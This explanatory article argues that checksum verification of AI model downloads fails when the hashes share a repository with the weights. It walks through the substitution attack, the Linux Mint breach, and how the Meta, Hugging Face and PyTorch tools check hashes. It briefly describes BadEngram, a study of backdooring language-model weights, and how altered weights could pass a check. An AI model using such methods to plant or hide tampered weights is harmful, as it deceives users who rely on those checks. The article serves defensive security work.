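# Why checksum verification fails when the hashes and the model share a repository

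## What does a matching hash prove about a downloaded model?

In checksum verification, a user runs a program to compute a hash, a short value derived from the contents of a downloaded file, and compares it with the hash the publisher posted. If the two match, the user accepts the file. Software publishers have posted hashes beside their downloads for decades, and people who share AI models now do the same. The method reliably catches damaged downloads, but it is much less effective against an attacker when the hash is stored in the same place as the file, because anyone who can change the file can usually change the hash too.

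### The files that make up a model

A trained language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. Publishers commonly store the weights in safetensors, a file format that holds named arrays of numbers, and split a large model across several files. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, splitting limits the memory needed to load the model. A small index file lists which file contains each array.

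A model's weights are unusable without other files. A configuration file gives the architecture, including the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the vocabulary size. Tokenizer files set out how to cut text into the pieces that the model takes as input. Some publishers also add their own Python code. The guide *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) points out that the configuration does not fully define what the model computes, and that the names of the arrays are only conventions until some code interprets them. The model's behaviour therefore depends on all of these files, and a hash of the weights covers only some of them.

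A publisher keeps the files in a model repository, which is a folder with a version history. In Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, one command creates the repository and uploads the model, and running the same command on the tokenizer adds its files to the same repository. A model hub is a service that hosts many such repositories. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosts over two million models and builds its repositories on Git, the version-control system that programmers use for source code.

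### Hash functions

A hash function *H* takes a file of any length and returns a value of fixed length, the file's hash (also called its digest or checksum). *Hash Functions*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists SHA-256 as an approved algorithm. SHA-256 returns 256 bits, which programs usually print as 64 hexadecimal characters. The computation involves no secret, so anyone who has the file can compute the same hash. A tiny change to the input gives an unrelated output. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

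There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so different files with the same hash must exist. Security depends on nobody being able to find them. NIST expects an approved function to have the following properties, and cryptographers express their strength as the number of hash computations an attacker would need:

- **Preimage resistance:** given only a hash, nobody can feasibly find a file that produces it (about 2^256 computations for a 256-bit hash).
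- **Second-preimage resistance:** given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash (up to 2^256, and somewhat fewer for long files).
- **Collision resistance:** nobody can feasibly find any two different files that share a hash (about 2^128).

The collision figure is much lower because the attacker can choose both files. Someone who has hashed *n* files can compare about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair agrees by chance with probability 2^-256, so a match becomes likely once *n* approaches 2^128. Even so, a billion machines, each computing a trillion hashes a second, would need around eleven billion years to compute that many.

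Second preimages are slightly easier to find for longer files. NIST's formula for SHA-256 subtracts log₂(length/512) from the 256 bits of security, with the length in bits. For a 5-gigabyte weight file, this subtracts about 26 bits, so an attacker would still need about 2^230 computations, which is far too many to be practical.

MD5 and SHA-1 no longer resist collisions. MD5 outputs only 128 bits, and Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published working collisions for it in 2004. SHA-1 outputs 160 bits and should provide 80 bits of collision strength, but the same line of research found a shortcut through its design. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, citing both Wang's attack and the risk of brute force. Attackers can now also make chosen-prefix collisions, in which they pick two different beginnings and compute endings that make the hashes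 match. Reis (2026), in *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection*, calls SHA-1 broken because these collisions are practical. Git still uses SHA-1 in many places, and Reis describes the usual mitigation, a version of the function that also tests each input for signs of a manufactured collision.

SHA-256 has held up much better. It processes a file in blocks and puts each block through 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* set the earlier record at just under half of the steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised the practical record to 35. A follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reduced the complexity of a 36-step attack to 2^58.1, which is within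 reach of real computers. It also gave a 38-step attack, but with an impractical complexity of 2^104.3. The 39 steps in the title refer to SHA-256's larger sibling, SHA-512, and the method yields no effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256. For preimages, *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 47 steps, two more than the previous record, though only in theory. Progress has been quick by the standards of the field, but each added step makes an attack much harder, and nobody has an attack on all 64.

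Collisions in a broken hash function such as MD5 help an attacker only if the attacker had a hand in the original file. Suppose a publisher has released a model with an honest MD5 hash, and a stranger wants to pass off a tampered copy. The stranger did not choose the original file and so needs a second preimage, but the known preimage attacks on MD5, which Guo and colleagues also improved, are still theoretical. A dishonest contributor, however, could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, let reviewers approve the harmless one, and swap in the other later. Such a collision can defeat a checksum comparison or, as AQtive Guard's *Hash functions* notes, help to forge a digital signature. With SHA-256, which the rest of the argument assumes, neither attack is feasible.

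### The acceptance rule

Let *m* be the file that the user has downloaded and *d* the expected hash, meaning the published or saved value against which the user compares. The check is then a single rule:

> Accept *m* if *H*(*m*) = *d*.

To check a whole model, the user needs a hash manifest, which lists each file with its expected hash. The user then applies the rule to every file in the manifest.

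Someone, at some time, computed *d* from a file *m*₀, so *d* = *H*(*m*₀). If *H*(*m*) = *d* as well, then *m* and *m*₀ have the same hash. Since nobody can find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, *m* and *m*₀ must be identical down to the last bit. A match therefore proves that the user has the file from which *d* was computed. It does not show who computed *d*, when they computed it, or whether *m*₀ was the publisher's file.

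The source of the expected hash determines what a match proves. Two users might download the same weight file, run the same check, and both get a match. The first uses a hash she computed in March, when she tested the model, so she knows the file has not changed since then, which may be all she wants to know. The second takes his expected hash from a text file in the same repository as the model, so he knows only that two files in the repository agree with each other.

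Security writers distinguish integrity, which means that a file is the same as some reference version, from authenticity, which means that it comes from the party it is said to come from. Sysax's *Integrity vs Authenticity*, a primer from a maker of file-transfer software, compares a hash to a tally written on a package. Anyone can check the contents against the tally to see if something fell out on the way, but anyone can also cross the tally out and write a new one. According to Sysax, a bare hash is enough for someone restoring a backup who made the reference hash personally and worries only about disk errors, but not for someone downloading software that an adversary may have swapped along with its hash.

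CERT/CC's *Verification of Downloaded Software*, a 2001 advisory from the computer-emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that checksums give no information about who generated them or when. CERT/CC still counted a match as "some evidence" that nobody had modified the files, which seems about right for a user who has nothing better, but its first recommendation was to verify cryptographic signatures. For downloads with neither a signature nor a checksum, it recommended a thorough examination of the source code. That advice does not carry over to models because, although a user can read a configuration file or a short Python script, nobody can tell by reading several billion weights whether someone has altered them. Model users therefore depend on the hash comparison more than software users did in 2001, and the origin of the expected hash matters more to them.

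### Signatures and HTTPS

A digital signature can show that a file came from its publisher. The publisher generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. To sign a file, the publisher computes its hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the hash and the key, but only the holder of the private key can make a new signature. If an attacker changes the file, its hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. A publisher can also cover a whole model by signing a hash manifest, as in the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS). The user still needs a way to get the right public key. Ullrich, in *Top 25 Series*, observes that people often obtain the key at the same time as the signature and the code, and a key obtained that way deserves no more trust than a hash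 obtained the same way.

Most users already rely on digital signatures without noticing, through HTTPS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". As Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes, the browser first uses a digital signature to check that it has reached the authentic website, and the two sides then encrypt their traffic with a shared key. Someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi network, or a router further along, therefore cannot read a model download or a hash on a web page, or alter either one without the browser detecting the change.

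Signatures and HTTPS both depend on mathematics beyond hash functions, and some of it has recently come into doubt. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. According to both companies, the public faces no immediate threat from these discoveries. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither company nor the US government had identified the affected standards. A few days earlier, the National Security Agency had told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods, some of which are widely used to secure websites and sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the agency did not call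 those methods broken in its guidance.

Hashing itself is probably unaffected, although the evidence is indirect. Anthropic and OpenAI exempt NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. One of these, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, depends on the security of hash functions such as SHA-256. The disclosure changes little for a download today, but a publisher who needs signatures to stay valid for many years has a reason to look at the newer schemes.

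HTTPS protects the connection between a browser and a model hub. It authenticates the hub's server, but not the publisher of any particular model, and it doesn't control what the server stores. If somebody has replaced a weight file in a repository, the hub sends the replacement over a secure connection, exactly as the attacker uploaded it. In 2001, CERT/CC recommended signatures as protection against changes "either on the server or in transit", and HTTPS covers only changes in transit. A hash fetched from the same server over the same connection can reveal a truncated download or a faulty disk, but it is no safer from tampering on the server than the model.

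## Why does the check still pass when an attacker can change the repository?

The publisher, the hub's operator and anyone who steals the publisher's password have write access to the repository, meaning they can change what it serves. If the hash manifest is in the same repository as the weights, anyone with write access can replace both a file and its expected hash. The user then compares the attacker's file with the attacker's hash, and the two match.

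### The substitution

Suppose a publisher has uploaded a file *m*₀ and its hash *d* = *H*(*m*₀). An attacker with write access does the following:

1. Choose any replacement file *m*′.
2. Compute *d*′ = *H*(*m*′).
3. Overwrite *m*₀ with *m*′, and overwrite *d* with *d*′.

The user downloads *m*′ and *d*′, computes *H*(*m*′) and applies the acceptance rule. A hash function always gives the same output for the same input, so every user who runs the check correctly gets *d*′, as the attacker did, and accepts the replacement.

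Checksum verification depends on protecting the hash from tampering. *Hash Functions and Data Integrity* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1996) describes the normal procedure, in which someone computes a message's hash and protects the hash, though not the message, until someone later recomputes it and compares. Hashing thus reduces the problem of protecting a large file to that of protecting a few dozen bytes, but a manifest in the repository has no more protection than the weights do. Smart, in *Cryptography*, likewise warns that an attacker could tamper with the hash unless something protects it, such as a digital signature.

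A stronger *H* does not prevent the substitution, so moving from MD5 to SHA-256 would not help. As Sysax notes, whatever the algorithm, the attacker simply hashes the substitute and publishes the result. Computing that hash takes a laptop a few seconds. If the attacker could not change *d*, they would need a second preimage, which is infeasible to find for SHA-256. An attacker who can overwrite *d* needs neither a second preimage nor a collision, because the replacement can have a different hash from the genuine file. *H* still works as designed. Posting a second full copy of the model for users to compare byte by byte would not help either if the attacker could overwrite both copies.

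A secret key would stop step 2. Smart describes message authentication codes, which are check values computed from a file and a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot compute the right value for a new file. But checking the value requires the same key, so the publisher of a public model would have to give the key to every downloader, including the attacker. Digital signatures avoid this problem because checking one requires only the public key.

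For a model with many files, the attacker has to update only the manifest lines for the files that changed. *BadEngram* (2026), which describes a way to plant a backdoor in the memory components of language models, gives a realistic example. Its attack on a Qwen model alters six arrays in the weights, which changes the hash of any weight file that contains one of them. The paper supplies a verifier that authenticates the manifest before recomputing any hashes. In a test on the full model, the verifier accepted the original and rejected the altered version. Without the authentication step, an attacker with write access could replace the old hashes in the manifest with those of the altered files, and the altered model would pass.

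### A worked example

Two tiny text files can stand in for the genuine and malicious weights, since the hash program does not care what a file contains. The publisher creates a file containing the three characters "abc" and writes its hash to a manifest called SHA256SUMS:

```
printf 'abc' > model.safetensors
sha256sum model.safetensors > SHA256SUMS
```

The manifest now has one line, with the hash that DI Management's *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3* also lists for "abc":

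```
ba7816bf8f01cfea414140de5dae2223b00361a396177a9cb410ff61f20015ad  model.safetensors
```

A user who has downloaded both files runs `sha256sum -c SHA256SUMS`. The program reads the manifest, hashes the file it names and compares:

```
model.safetensors: OK
```

Now an attacker replaces the file's contents with "hello" but leaves the manifest alone:

```
printf 'hello' > model.safetensors
```

The user's check fails, because the manifest still holds the hash of "abc":

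```
model.safetensors: FAILED
sha256sum: WARNING: 1 computed checksum did NOT match
```

To fix this, the attacker runs the same command that the publisher ran at the start:

```
sha256sum model.safetensors > SHA256SUMS
```

The manifest line becomes:

```
2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824  model.safetensors
```

The user runs the check again and sees:

```
model.safetensors: OK
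```

This is the same message, character for character, that the genuine file produced. The program does not print the hash, and few users would remember 64 hexadecimal characters if it did. (Readers who try this should use `printf` and not `echo`, which adds a line break and so gives different hashes.)

### Which attackers does the check stop?

The result of the check depends on whether an attacker can change the file, the hash or both. The table covers the case where the manifest is in the model repository and the user has no other source for the expected hash.

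| Attacker or fault | Can change the file? | Can change the hash? | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | Yes | Yes, but not so that it matches | Yes |
| Network interceptor, plain HTTP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network interceptor, HTTPS | No | No | Not needed: the browser rejects altered data |
| Compromised mirror or content-delivery server that serves only the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
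| Compromised mirror or content-delivery server that serves weights and manifest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holder of the publisher's account | Yes | Yes | No |
| The hub itself | Yes | Yes | No |

Checksums work best against random corruption. A disk error might damage the file, the manifest or both, but it will practically never leave them matching.

Malicious mirrors and content-delivery servers, which hold copies of files for users to download from nearby, are the only attackers in the table that a bare hash can stop, and only when the manifest comes from the hub and the weights come from the copy. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an arrangement without that separation. The project trained a reasoning model on computers around the world, and its training machines sent each new version of the weights through relay servers. Every receiving machine computed the SHA-256 hash of the assembled weights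 and discarded them if it differed from a reference hash, which had also come through the relays. This was a sensible way to catch damaged or wrongly assembled weights, which could have led to a penalty for a participant. However, a malicious relay could still have passed this comparison by rewriting both the weights and the hash.

The check gives the same result whether the publisher, a dishonest colleague or a thief controls the publisher's account. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls centralized model repositories high-value targets and warns that their own security controls may not hold against sophisticated adversaries with persistent access. An attacker who keeps write access can redo the substitution after every repair.

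The hub has the most power. It could serve the altered pair to one user and the genuine pair to everyone else, so other people's successful checks would not show that this user's copy is genuine. It may also supply the program that does the checking. *Spreading huge free software without internet connection, via self-replicating USB keys* (2013) discusses this problem for USB sticks that carry mathematical software and can be copied from user to user. An attacker could also modify the checksum tools on a stick, so the paper recommends that users check it against the project's website with their own tools.

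### The standard names: CAPEC-145 and CWE-494

MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack methods and software weaknesses, calls this substitution "checksum spoofing" (CAPEC-145). An adversary modifies a message and then modifies its checksum so that the recipient's calculation agrees. In MITRE's entry, the adversary intercepts the message in transit, can alter its checksum, and knows enough to compute a new one. The description also fits an attacker with write access to a repository, except that they don't have to intercept anything because the hub delivers the altered files.

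The corresponding weakness on the user's side is CWE-494, "Download of Code Without Integrity Check". The title mentions only integrity, but MITRE's entry, last revised in October 2026, defines the weakness as running downloaded code "without sufficiently verifying the origin and integrity of the code". A program that checks a download against a hash from the same repository still has this weakness, because it checks integrity only in a limited sense and does not verify origin. MITRE rates encryption in transit as only a partial solution and recommends that download programs verify cryptographic signatures. The entry covers source code and executables, so it applies directly to the Python files that some publishers put in model repositories, and by analogy to weights.

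The two entries do not refer to each other. *CWE-354*, a listing by Croatia's national computer-emergency team, CERT.hr, connects checksum spoofing to a different weakness, in which software skips a checksum comparison or does it incorrectly. That weakness is a poor fit for the substitution, because the user's software compares the values correctly. The problem is where the expected value came from, which CWE-494 describes better.

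### Linux Mint, 2016

The best-known example of this attack in ordinary software happened on February 20, 2016, when intruders broke into the website of Linux Mint, a popular free operating system, through its WordPress installation. They changed the download links for one edition, Linux Mint 17.3 Cinnamon, so that they led to a server with a modified disk image instead of to mirrors. bit-tech's *Linux Mint ISOs infected in WordPress attack* (2016) reports that the attackers had added a Trojan called Tsunami, which enrolled each new installation in a network of machines they could command remotely.

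The site also listed an MD5 hash for each image. gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* (2016) reported that the attacker had changed the listed checksum so that the malicious image would verify, and bit-tech reported the same. The project's own account is a little less specific. Linux Mint's founder, Clement Lefebvre, said the intrusion had affected "the MD5 and the links pointing to the mirrors". When a reader asked why the attacker had changed only the links and not the displayed hashes, Lefebvre answered that the intruders could change anything in the database, including both. The listed hashes may not have been wrong for the whole day, but the intruders could have changed them at any time.

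The damage was modest. *Hacker Explains How He Put "Backdoor" in Hundreds of Linux Mint Downloads* reports the attacker's claim to control a "few hundred" installations, out of more than a thousand downloads that day. No source reports how many victims had checked the hash first. At least one user had not, and wrote on the project's blog after spending hours installing the image that skipping the check had been stupid. But the check could have passed anyway, because the attacker had altered the listing.

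Several readers blamed the site's lack of HTTPS. Lefebvre agreed to add it but pointed out that it would not have helped against an intruder on the server. The recovery had the same problem, because the project told readers to compare their images with a list of valid MD5 hashes that it published on its own WordPress blog. When one reader asked how anyone could know the hashes were genuine, Lefebvre directed the reader to a mirror in Ireland that held the hashes and a signed list of SHA-256 hashes. Meanwhile, the attacker changed the links a second time, and the project took the server offline.

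On the day of the attack, Micah Lee (2016) wrote in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* that a hacker who can modify the download link on a website can modify the checksum at the same time, even if it uses SHA-256. Lee recommended signatures instead. Linux Mint did sign its lists of hashes, but Lee found no mention of this on the download page and no instructions for checking the signatures. *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in CNCF TAG Security's catalogue of such attacks, records that the attackers compromised the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys. They therefore could not have signed a list containing the hash of their own image, so a user who already had the project's real public key could have detected the swap.

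Lee also criticized MD5 and wrote that it would not be difficult to make a malicious image with the same MD5 hash as the genuine one. A commenter correctly objected that this would have required a second preimage, whereas the practical attacks on MD5 produce only collisions. MD5 was still a poor choice, but its weakness did not matter in this attack, because anyone who could edit the listing could replace the old hash instead of matching it.

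### Is the check still worth running?

There are good reasons to run the check even when the hash and the model share a repository. The simplest is that it catches damaged downloads. Model files are large, interrupted transfers are common, and a corrupted weight file can waste hours of work. A user who only wants to detect accidental damage loses nothing by taking the hash from the repository.

An attacker who can change the repository can update the manifest with one command, then run the same check as the user to confirm that it passes. Some attackers surely forget to do this, as in the failed step of the worked example, so a failed check is always a good reason to stop, but it would be unwise to rely on that mistake. If the publisher or the hub has software that regenerates the manifest after every upload, the attacker doesn't have to update it at all. If the manifest lists only the weights,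 an attacker can alter the tokenizer or the Python code without changing the manifest, and every line will still pass.

The strongest reply is that people who saved the old hash, or can find it elsewhere, will notice the change. This happened at Linux Mint, where Lefebvre credited the quick alarm to users who found "contradicting MD5s". They could do this because copies of the hashes existed in many places. In 2001, CERT/CC had warned that an intruder could replace both software and checksums, and had advised users to compare checksums from several sources, such as mirror sites.

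The comparison that raised the alarm used a hash the attacker could not change, so it supports keeping hashes elsewhere rather than trusting the one in the repository. Detection also depends on someone making that comparison. A first-time downloader has no saved hash, and someone who has one may mistake the difference for a legitimate update, since publishers change their files too. At Linux Mint, the alarm came within a day, which protected later downloaders but not the few hundred people who had already installed the malicious image.

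## Where do model hubs keep their hashes, and what do their verification tools compare?

Someone downloading a model for the first time has no saved hash, so they usually rely on the publisher's or hub's software to get the expected one. Meta's and Hugging Face's tools both fetch it from the place that serves the model. The download function in PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, can get it from somewhere else.

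### Meta's checklist.chk

Meta offers the weights of its Llama language models on its own server and on Hugging Face. According to Meta's *Llama Models*, a user who downloads from Meta's server accepts a licence on the company's website, receives a "signed URL" by email and pastes it into a command-line program. The URL expires after 24 hours, and its signature lets the server confirm that Meta gave the user permission to download. The signature does not cover the contents of the files, so the user cannot check the model with it.

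The address contains an asterisk. For each file, Meta's program replaces the asterisk with the model's folder and the file's name, so every file comes from one folder on one server. One of those files is checklist.chk, a hash manifest of MD5 values. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model it is 156 bytes long, which is just enough for one line on each of the other three files (the weights, the settings and the tokenizer). The Hugging Face user kiddobellamy, in *Llama_Vision / checklist.chk*, posted a longer list with a copy of the 90-billion-parameter model. Its last three lines are:

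```
46710e35f5b08ecc8def7e11c07d9e76 ./consolidated.07.pth
da92bc05c55205211772d3c88795f1ae ./params.json
08292403f8b173e7524d7fba7bbbd2d3 ./tokenizer.model
```

When the download finishes, the program prints the location of the list and suggests an optional command, which Meta now ships as `llama-model verify-download`. The command opens checklist.chk in the model's folder on the user's disk, computes the MD5 hash of each listed file and compares it with the hash in the list. If they all match, it prints "All files verified successfully!"

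According to comments in Meta's code, the program uses MD5 "only for download integrity verification, not for security purposes", and a switch to SHA-256 is planned. Meta wrote in its description of the change that the developers added the command to catch the subtle corruption that can occur when writing very large files to disk. They made it a separate step because hashing the 405-billion-parameter model takes several minutes. MD5 is adequate for detecting such corruption, but neither it nor SHA-256 would protect against someone who can write to the folder on Meta's server that holds both the weights and the list of hashes. Anyone who reposts the model also controls both files in their copy.

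Without the optional command, the program checks very little. Its `verify_file_integrity` function only compares a file's size with the size the server reports, and the program calls it only to decide whether it can skip a file that is already on the disk.

Meta could quite easily have kept the hashes separate from the weights. Users install the download program from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and the program already lists each model's folder, file names and approximate storage needs. If that list had included hashes, an attacker with access to the weight server could not have changed them. The program uses the listed size of the weights to estimate disk space, then replaces that size with the one from the server.

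Many Llama users no longer download from Meta's server. *Downloading Models*, a guide for Meta's application-building toolkit Llama Stack, now recommends Hugging Face's command-line tool, which does not read checklist.chk.

### Pointers, trees and commits on Hugging Face

Publishers on Hugging Face do not have to write a hash manifest, because Git in effect builds one for them. Git copes badly with very large files, so the hub uses an extension called Git LFS (Large File Storage). The extension keeps the large file in separate storage and puts a small text file, called a pointer, in the repository. A pointer has three lines, giving the version of the format, the SHA-256 hash of the large file and its size in bytes. If the three-character "abc" file from the earlier example were a large file, the last two lines of its pointer would be:

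```
oid sha256:ba7816bf8f01cfea414140de5dae2223b00361a396177a9cb410ff61f20015ad
size 3
```

Hugging Face has since moved large files to Xet, a newer system that splits each file into chunks, but the repositories keep pointers in the same format. Small files, such as the configuration, go into Git directly.

Git then computes hashes of its own. It adds a short header to whatever it is hashing and, on Hugging Face, applies SHA-1. If *G* stands for this operation and *m* for a weight file, the hashes build on each other as follows:

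1. Git hashes the pointer: *b* = *G*(pointer). The pointer contains *H*(*m*), so a different weight file gives a different *b*.
2. Git lists the names of the files in a folder next to their hashes and hashes the list, which it calls a tree: *t* = *G*(names and hashes).
3. Git writes a commit, a short record that contains *t*, the identifier of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. It hashes this too: *c* = *G*(commit).

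The value *c* is the commit identifier, a string of 40 hexadecimal characters. Changing one byte of the weights changes *H*(*m*), and therefore *b*, *t* and *c*. The identifier also depends on the tokenizer, the configuration and any Python code, which a manifest of only the weights would omit. Someone who knows the genuine *c* can detect a change to any file in the repository by recomputing the hashes. The upper steps rely on SHA-1, but its known collisions are only useful to an attacker who helped prepare the original files.

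Most users never deal with a commit identifier. By default, the `hf download` command fetches the latest commit on the "main" branch, according to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*. A branch is a name that points to a commit, and it moves to the new commit whenever someone adds one. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* gives the example of a user who downloads from "main" when its latest commit is aaaaaa, and whose computer records that "main" means aaaaaa. After somebody adds commit bbbbbb, the next download changes the record to bbbbbb and fetches whatever that commit contains.

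### The hashes after an attacker's upload

Suppose an attacker with write access replaces "abc" with "hello". One `hf upload` command is enough, and the hashes change like this:

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash in the pointer | ba7816bf… | 2cf24dba… |
| Size in the pointer | 3 | 5 |
| Git's hash of the pointer | *b* | *b*′ |
| Git's hash of the file list | *t* | *t*′ |
| Latest commit on "main" | *c* | *c*′, which names *c* as the previous commit |

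Every value in the right-hand column is correct for the new file. The attacker in the checksum example had to run `sha256sum` again, but here the upload software computes the new values automatically. An honest update by the publisher would change the same values, so users can't tell from the hashes whether the publisher or an attacker replaced the file.

The history does show that somebody changed the file, and when. A user who had pinned *c*, meaning that they recorded it and accepted nothing else, would not receive the new file, but everyone who follows "main" would. The hub and everyone with write access to the repository therefore control the expected hash.

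Hugging Face also offers storage called buckets, which it recommends for files that change often, such as training checkpoints. Buckets are not based on Git and keep no file history, so a user who downloads weights from one has no commit identifier to record.

### What does an ordinary download check?

The `hf download` command relies on a Python library called huggingface_hub. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows how the library fetches a file over a plain web connection:

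1. It requests information about the file from the hub. The reply includes the commit identifier, the size and an ETag, which is a label for that version of the file. For a large file the ETag is the SHA-256 hash, and for a small one it is Git's SHA-1 hash.
2. It downloads the contents to a temporary file.
3. It counts the bytes and stops with an error if the count differs from the size in the hub's reply.
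4. It moves the file into a local cache and uses the ETag as the file's name.

The library has the expected hash before the download begins, but it never hashes the file that arrives. Newer versions still check only the size on this route. The library copies cache file names such as 403450e2… from the hub's reply, so a damaged file of the right length would get the same name as an intact one. These names are easy to mistake for hashes calculated from the downloaded file.

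The code computes a SHA-256 hash only when the user downloads to an ordinary folder that already contains a large file of the same name and the library has no record of where that file came from. It hashes the existing file to find out whether it can skip the download. If the user requests an exact commit and the cache already holds the file, the library returns the cached copy without checking anything.

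If a file is in Xet storage and the user has installed the hf_xet package, the library passes the file's content hash and size to hf_xet, which fetches the chunks and reassembles them. The library makes no comparison of its own afterwards. Any check that hf_xet makes against that hash can protect against damage or a faulty storage server, but the hash still came from the hub.

A size check offers almost no protection against an attacker. The size of a weight file depends mostly on how many numbers it holds and in what format, so an attacker can change the numbers without changing the size.

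A bare hash can stop only an attacker who has compromised the delivery server. The hub itself supplies the ETag, but it redirects requests for large files to a content-delivery network. A plain download never checks the delivered weights against the ETag, so the user has to run a second command to detect this attack.

### The `hf cache verify` command

That second command is `hf cache verify`, which the developer hanouticelina (2025) proposed in October 2025. It fetches the hub's list of files for a chosen revision, matches it to the files on disk, hashes each local file and compares the result with the hub's hash. It uses SHA-256 for large files and Git's version of SHA-1 for small ones. If everything agrees, it prints "All checksums match." Otherwise it lists the mismatches and exits with an error code, so an automated script can stop.

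By default, the command only warns about files that are missing or that the hub does not list. A reviewer of the proposal asked for this because people often download only part of a repository. This default is reasonable, but a stray Python file in the model's folder will not make verification fail unless the user adds `--fail-on-extra-files`.

A pass shows that the local files it compared match those the hub now lists for that revision, which is more than an ordinary download establishes. The command can detect disk errors, files modified by another program, and weights that a delivery server has tampered with. A pass does not show that the publisher uploaded the files, and it is unrelated to the "Verified" badge the hub gives some organisations. If an attacker replaced the weights on the hub before the user downloaded them, the hub lists the replacement's hash and the command reports success.

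The check can even reject a genuine copy and accept a tampered one. Suppose a user saves a genuine copy of a model in an ordinary folder in March, an attacker replaces the weights on the hub in April, and the user compares the folder with the current "main" branch in May. The command reports a mismatch because the genuine file differs from the one now on the hub. If the user assumes the local copy is damaged and downloads the model again, they will install the attacker's version, and the next check will pass.

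The user can avoid this by giving the command the exact commit identifier from March. Someone who steals the publisher's account cannot feasibly make different files with the same identifier. The hub itself is harder to guard against, because `hf cache verify` accepts the hub's list of hashes for that commit without recomputing the tree and commit hashes to check that they match the identifier. Fetching the repository with Git provides a stronger check, because Git recomputes the hashes of the commits, trees and pointers it receives, and Git LFS compares each large file it downloads with the SHA-256 hash in the pointer.

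### PyTorch's hash in the file name

PyTorch's `load_state_dict_from_url` function downloads weights from a web address. If the caller turns on `check_hash`, the function takes the expected hash from the file's name. For example, one file of weights for the ResNet-50 image classifier is named resnet50-0676ba61.pth, where 0676ba61 is the first eight hexadecimal digits of the file's SHA-256 hash. The function hashes the download and raises an error if the result does not begin with those digits.

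A hash in a file name is no safer than one in a text file if the user copies the name from the server that holds the weights, because an attacker with access to that server could upload a new file under a new name and change the link. For the hash to help, the name needs to be stored elsewhere, as it is in torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for image models. Torchvision's source code contains the full address of each set of pretrained weights, and the library turns on `check_hash` when it loads them. Users install torchvision as a package, often months before they download a particular model.

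An attacker who breaks into the download server can put different weights in resnet50-0676ba61.pth, but the user's installed copy of torchvision will still request that name and look for a hash that starts with 0676ba61. To change the expected value, the attacker would also have to publish an altered version of torchvision and wait for the user to install it. The same organisation is responsible for the server and torchvision, so a dishonest insider might manage this, but an intruder with access only to the download server could not.

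The arrangement is sound, but eight digits are too few because they represent only 32 bits. An attacker can prepare malicious weights and then vary a few unimportant bytes near the end of the file until the hash starts with the right digits. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds because each attempt has to hash only the last part of the file. The short fragment reliably catches accidental damage and would catch a careless attacker, but not one who knows how the check works. PyTorch's function accepts longer fragments, and a filename with all 64 digits would restore the full strength of SHA-256.

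Users can also miss the check without noticing. The option is off by default, the function skips the comparison if the file name contains no hash, and it does not rehash a file already in the local cache.

Publishers can separate the hashes from the model without help from a hub or a software library. On its *Verify* page, Norway's National Library (Nasjonalbiblioteket) offers a small signed package for checking its models. The user unzips it in the model's folder and runs a script that compares the files with the library's SHA-256 hashes. An attacker who had changed only the copy of the model that the user downloaded could not change those hashes. The user also has to trust the library's website for the script, because it runs on the user's computer.

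### What do other hubs check?

PyTorch Hub is PyTorch's service for sharing models. A user names a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and PyTorch Hub downloads the repository and runs its code to load the model. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) report in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that PyTorch Hub performs no automated security scanning or integrity checks. The downloaded code may itself call `load_state_dict_from_url` with a hash in the file name, but then anyone with write access to the GitHub repository controls the expected hash.

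The study compared five popular hubs: PyTorch Hub, Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub. It relied mainly on their official documentation, and found documented security measures only at Hugging Face and none at Kaggle, TensorFlow Hub or Keras Hub. Those three hubs may still run undocumented checks, but their users have no stated protection to rely on.

The measures that Digregorio and colleagues attribute to Hugging Face are scans rather than hash comparisons. The hub runs an antivirus program on every upload and looks for passwords and keys that publishers have left in by mistake. It also inspects pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened, and passes models to scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. If the scans find nothing, the hub marks the model "Safe".

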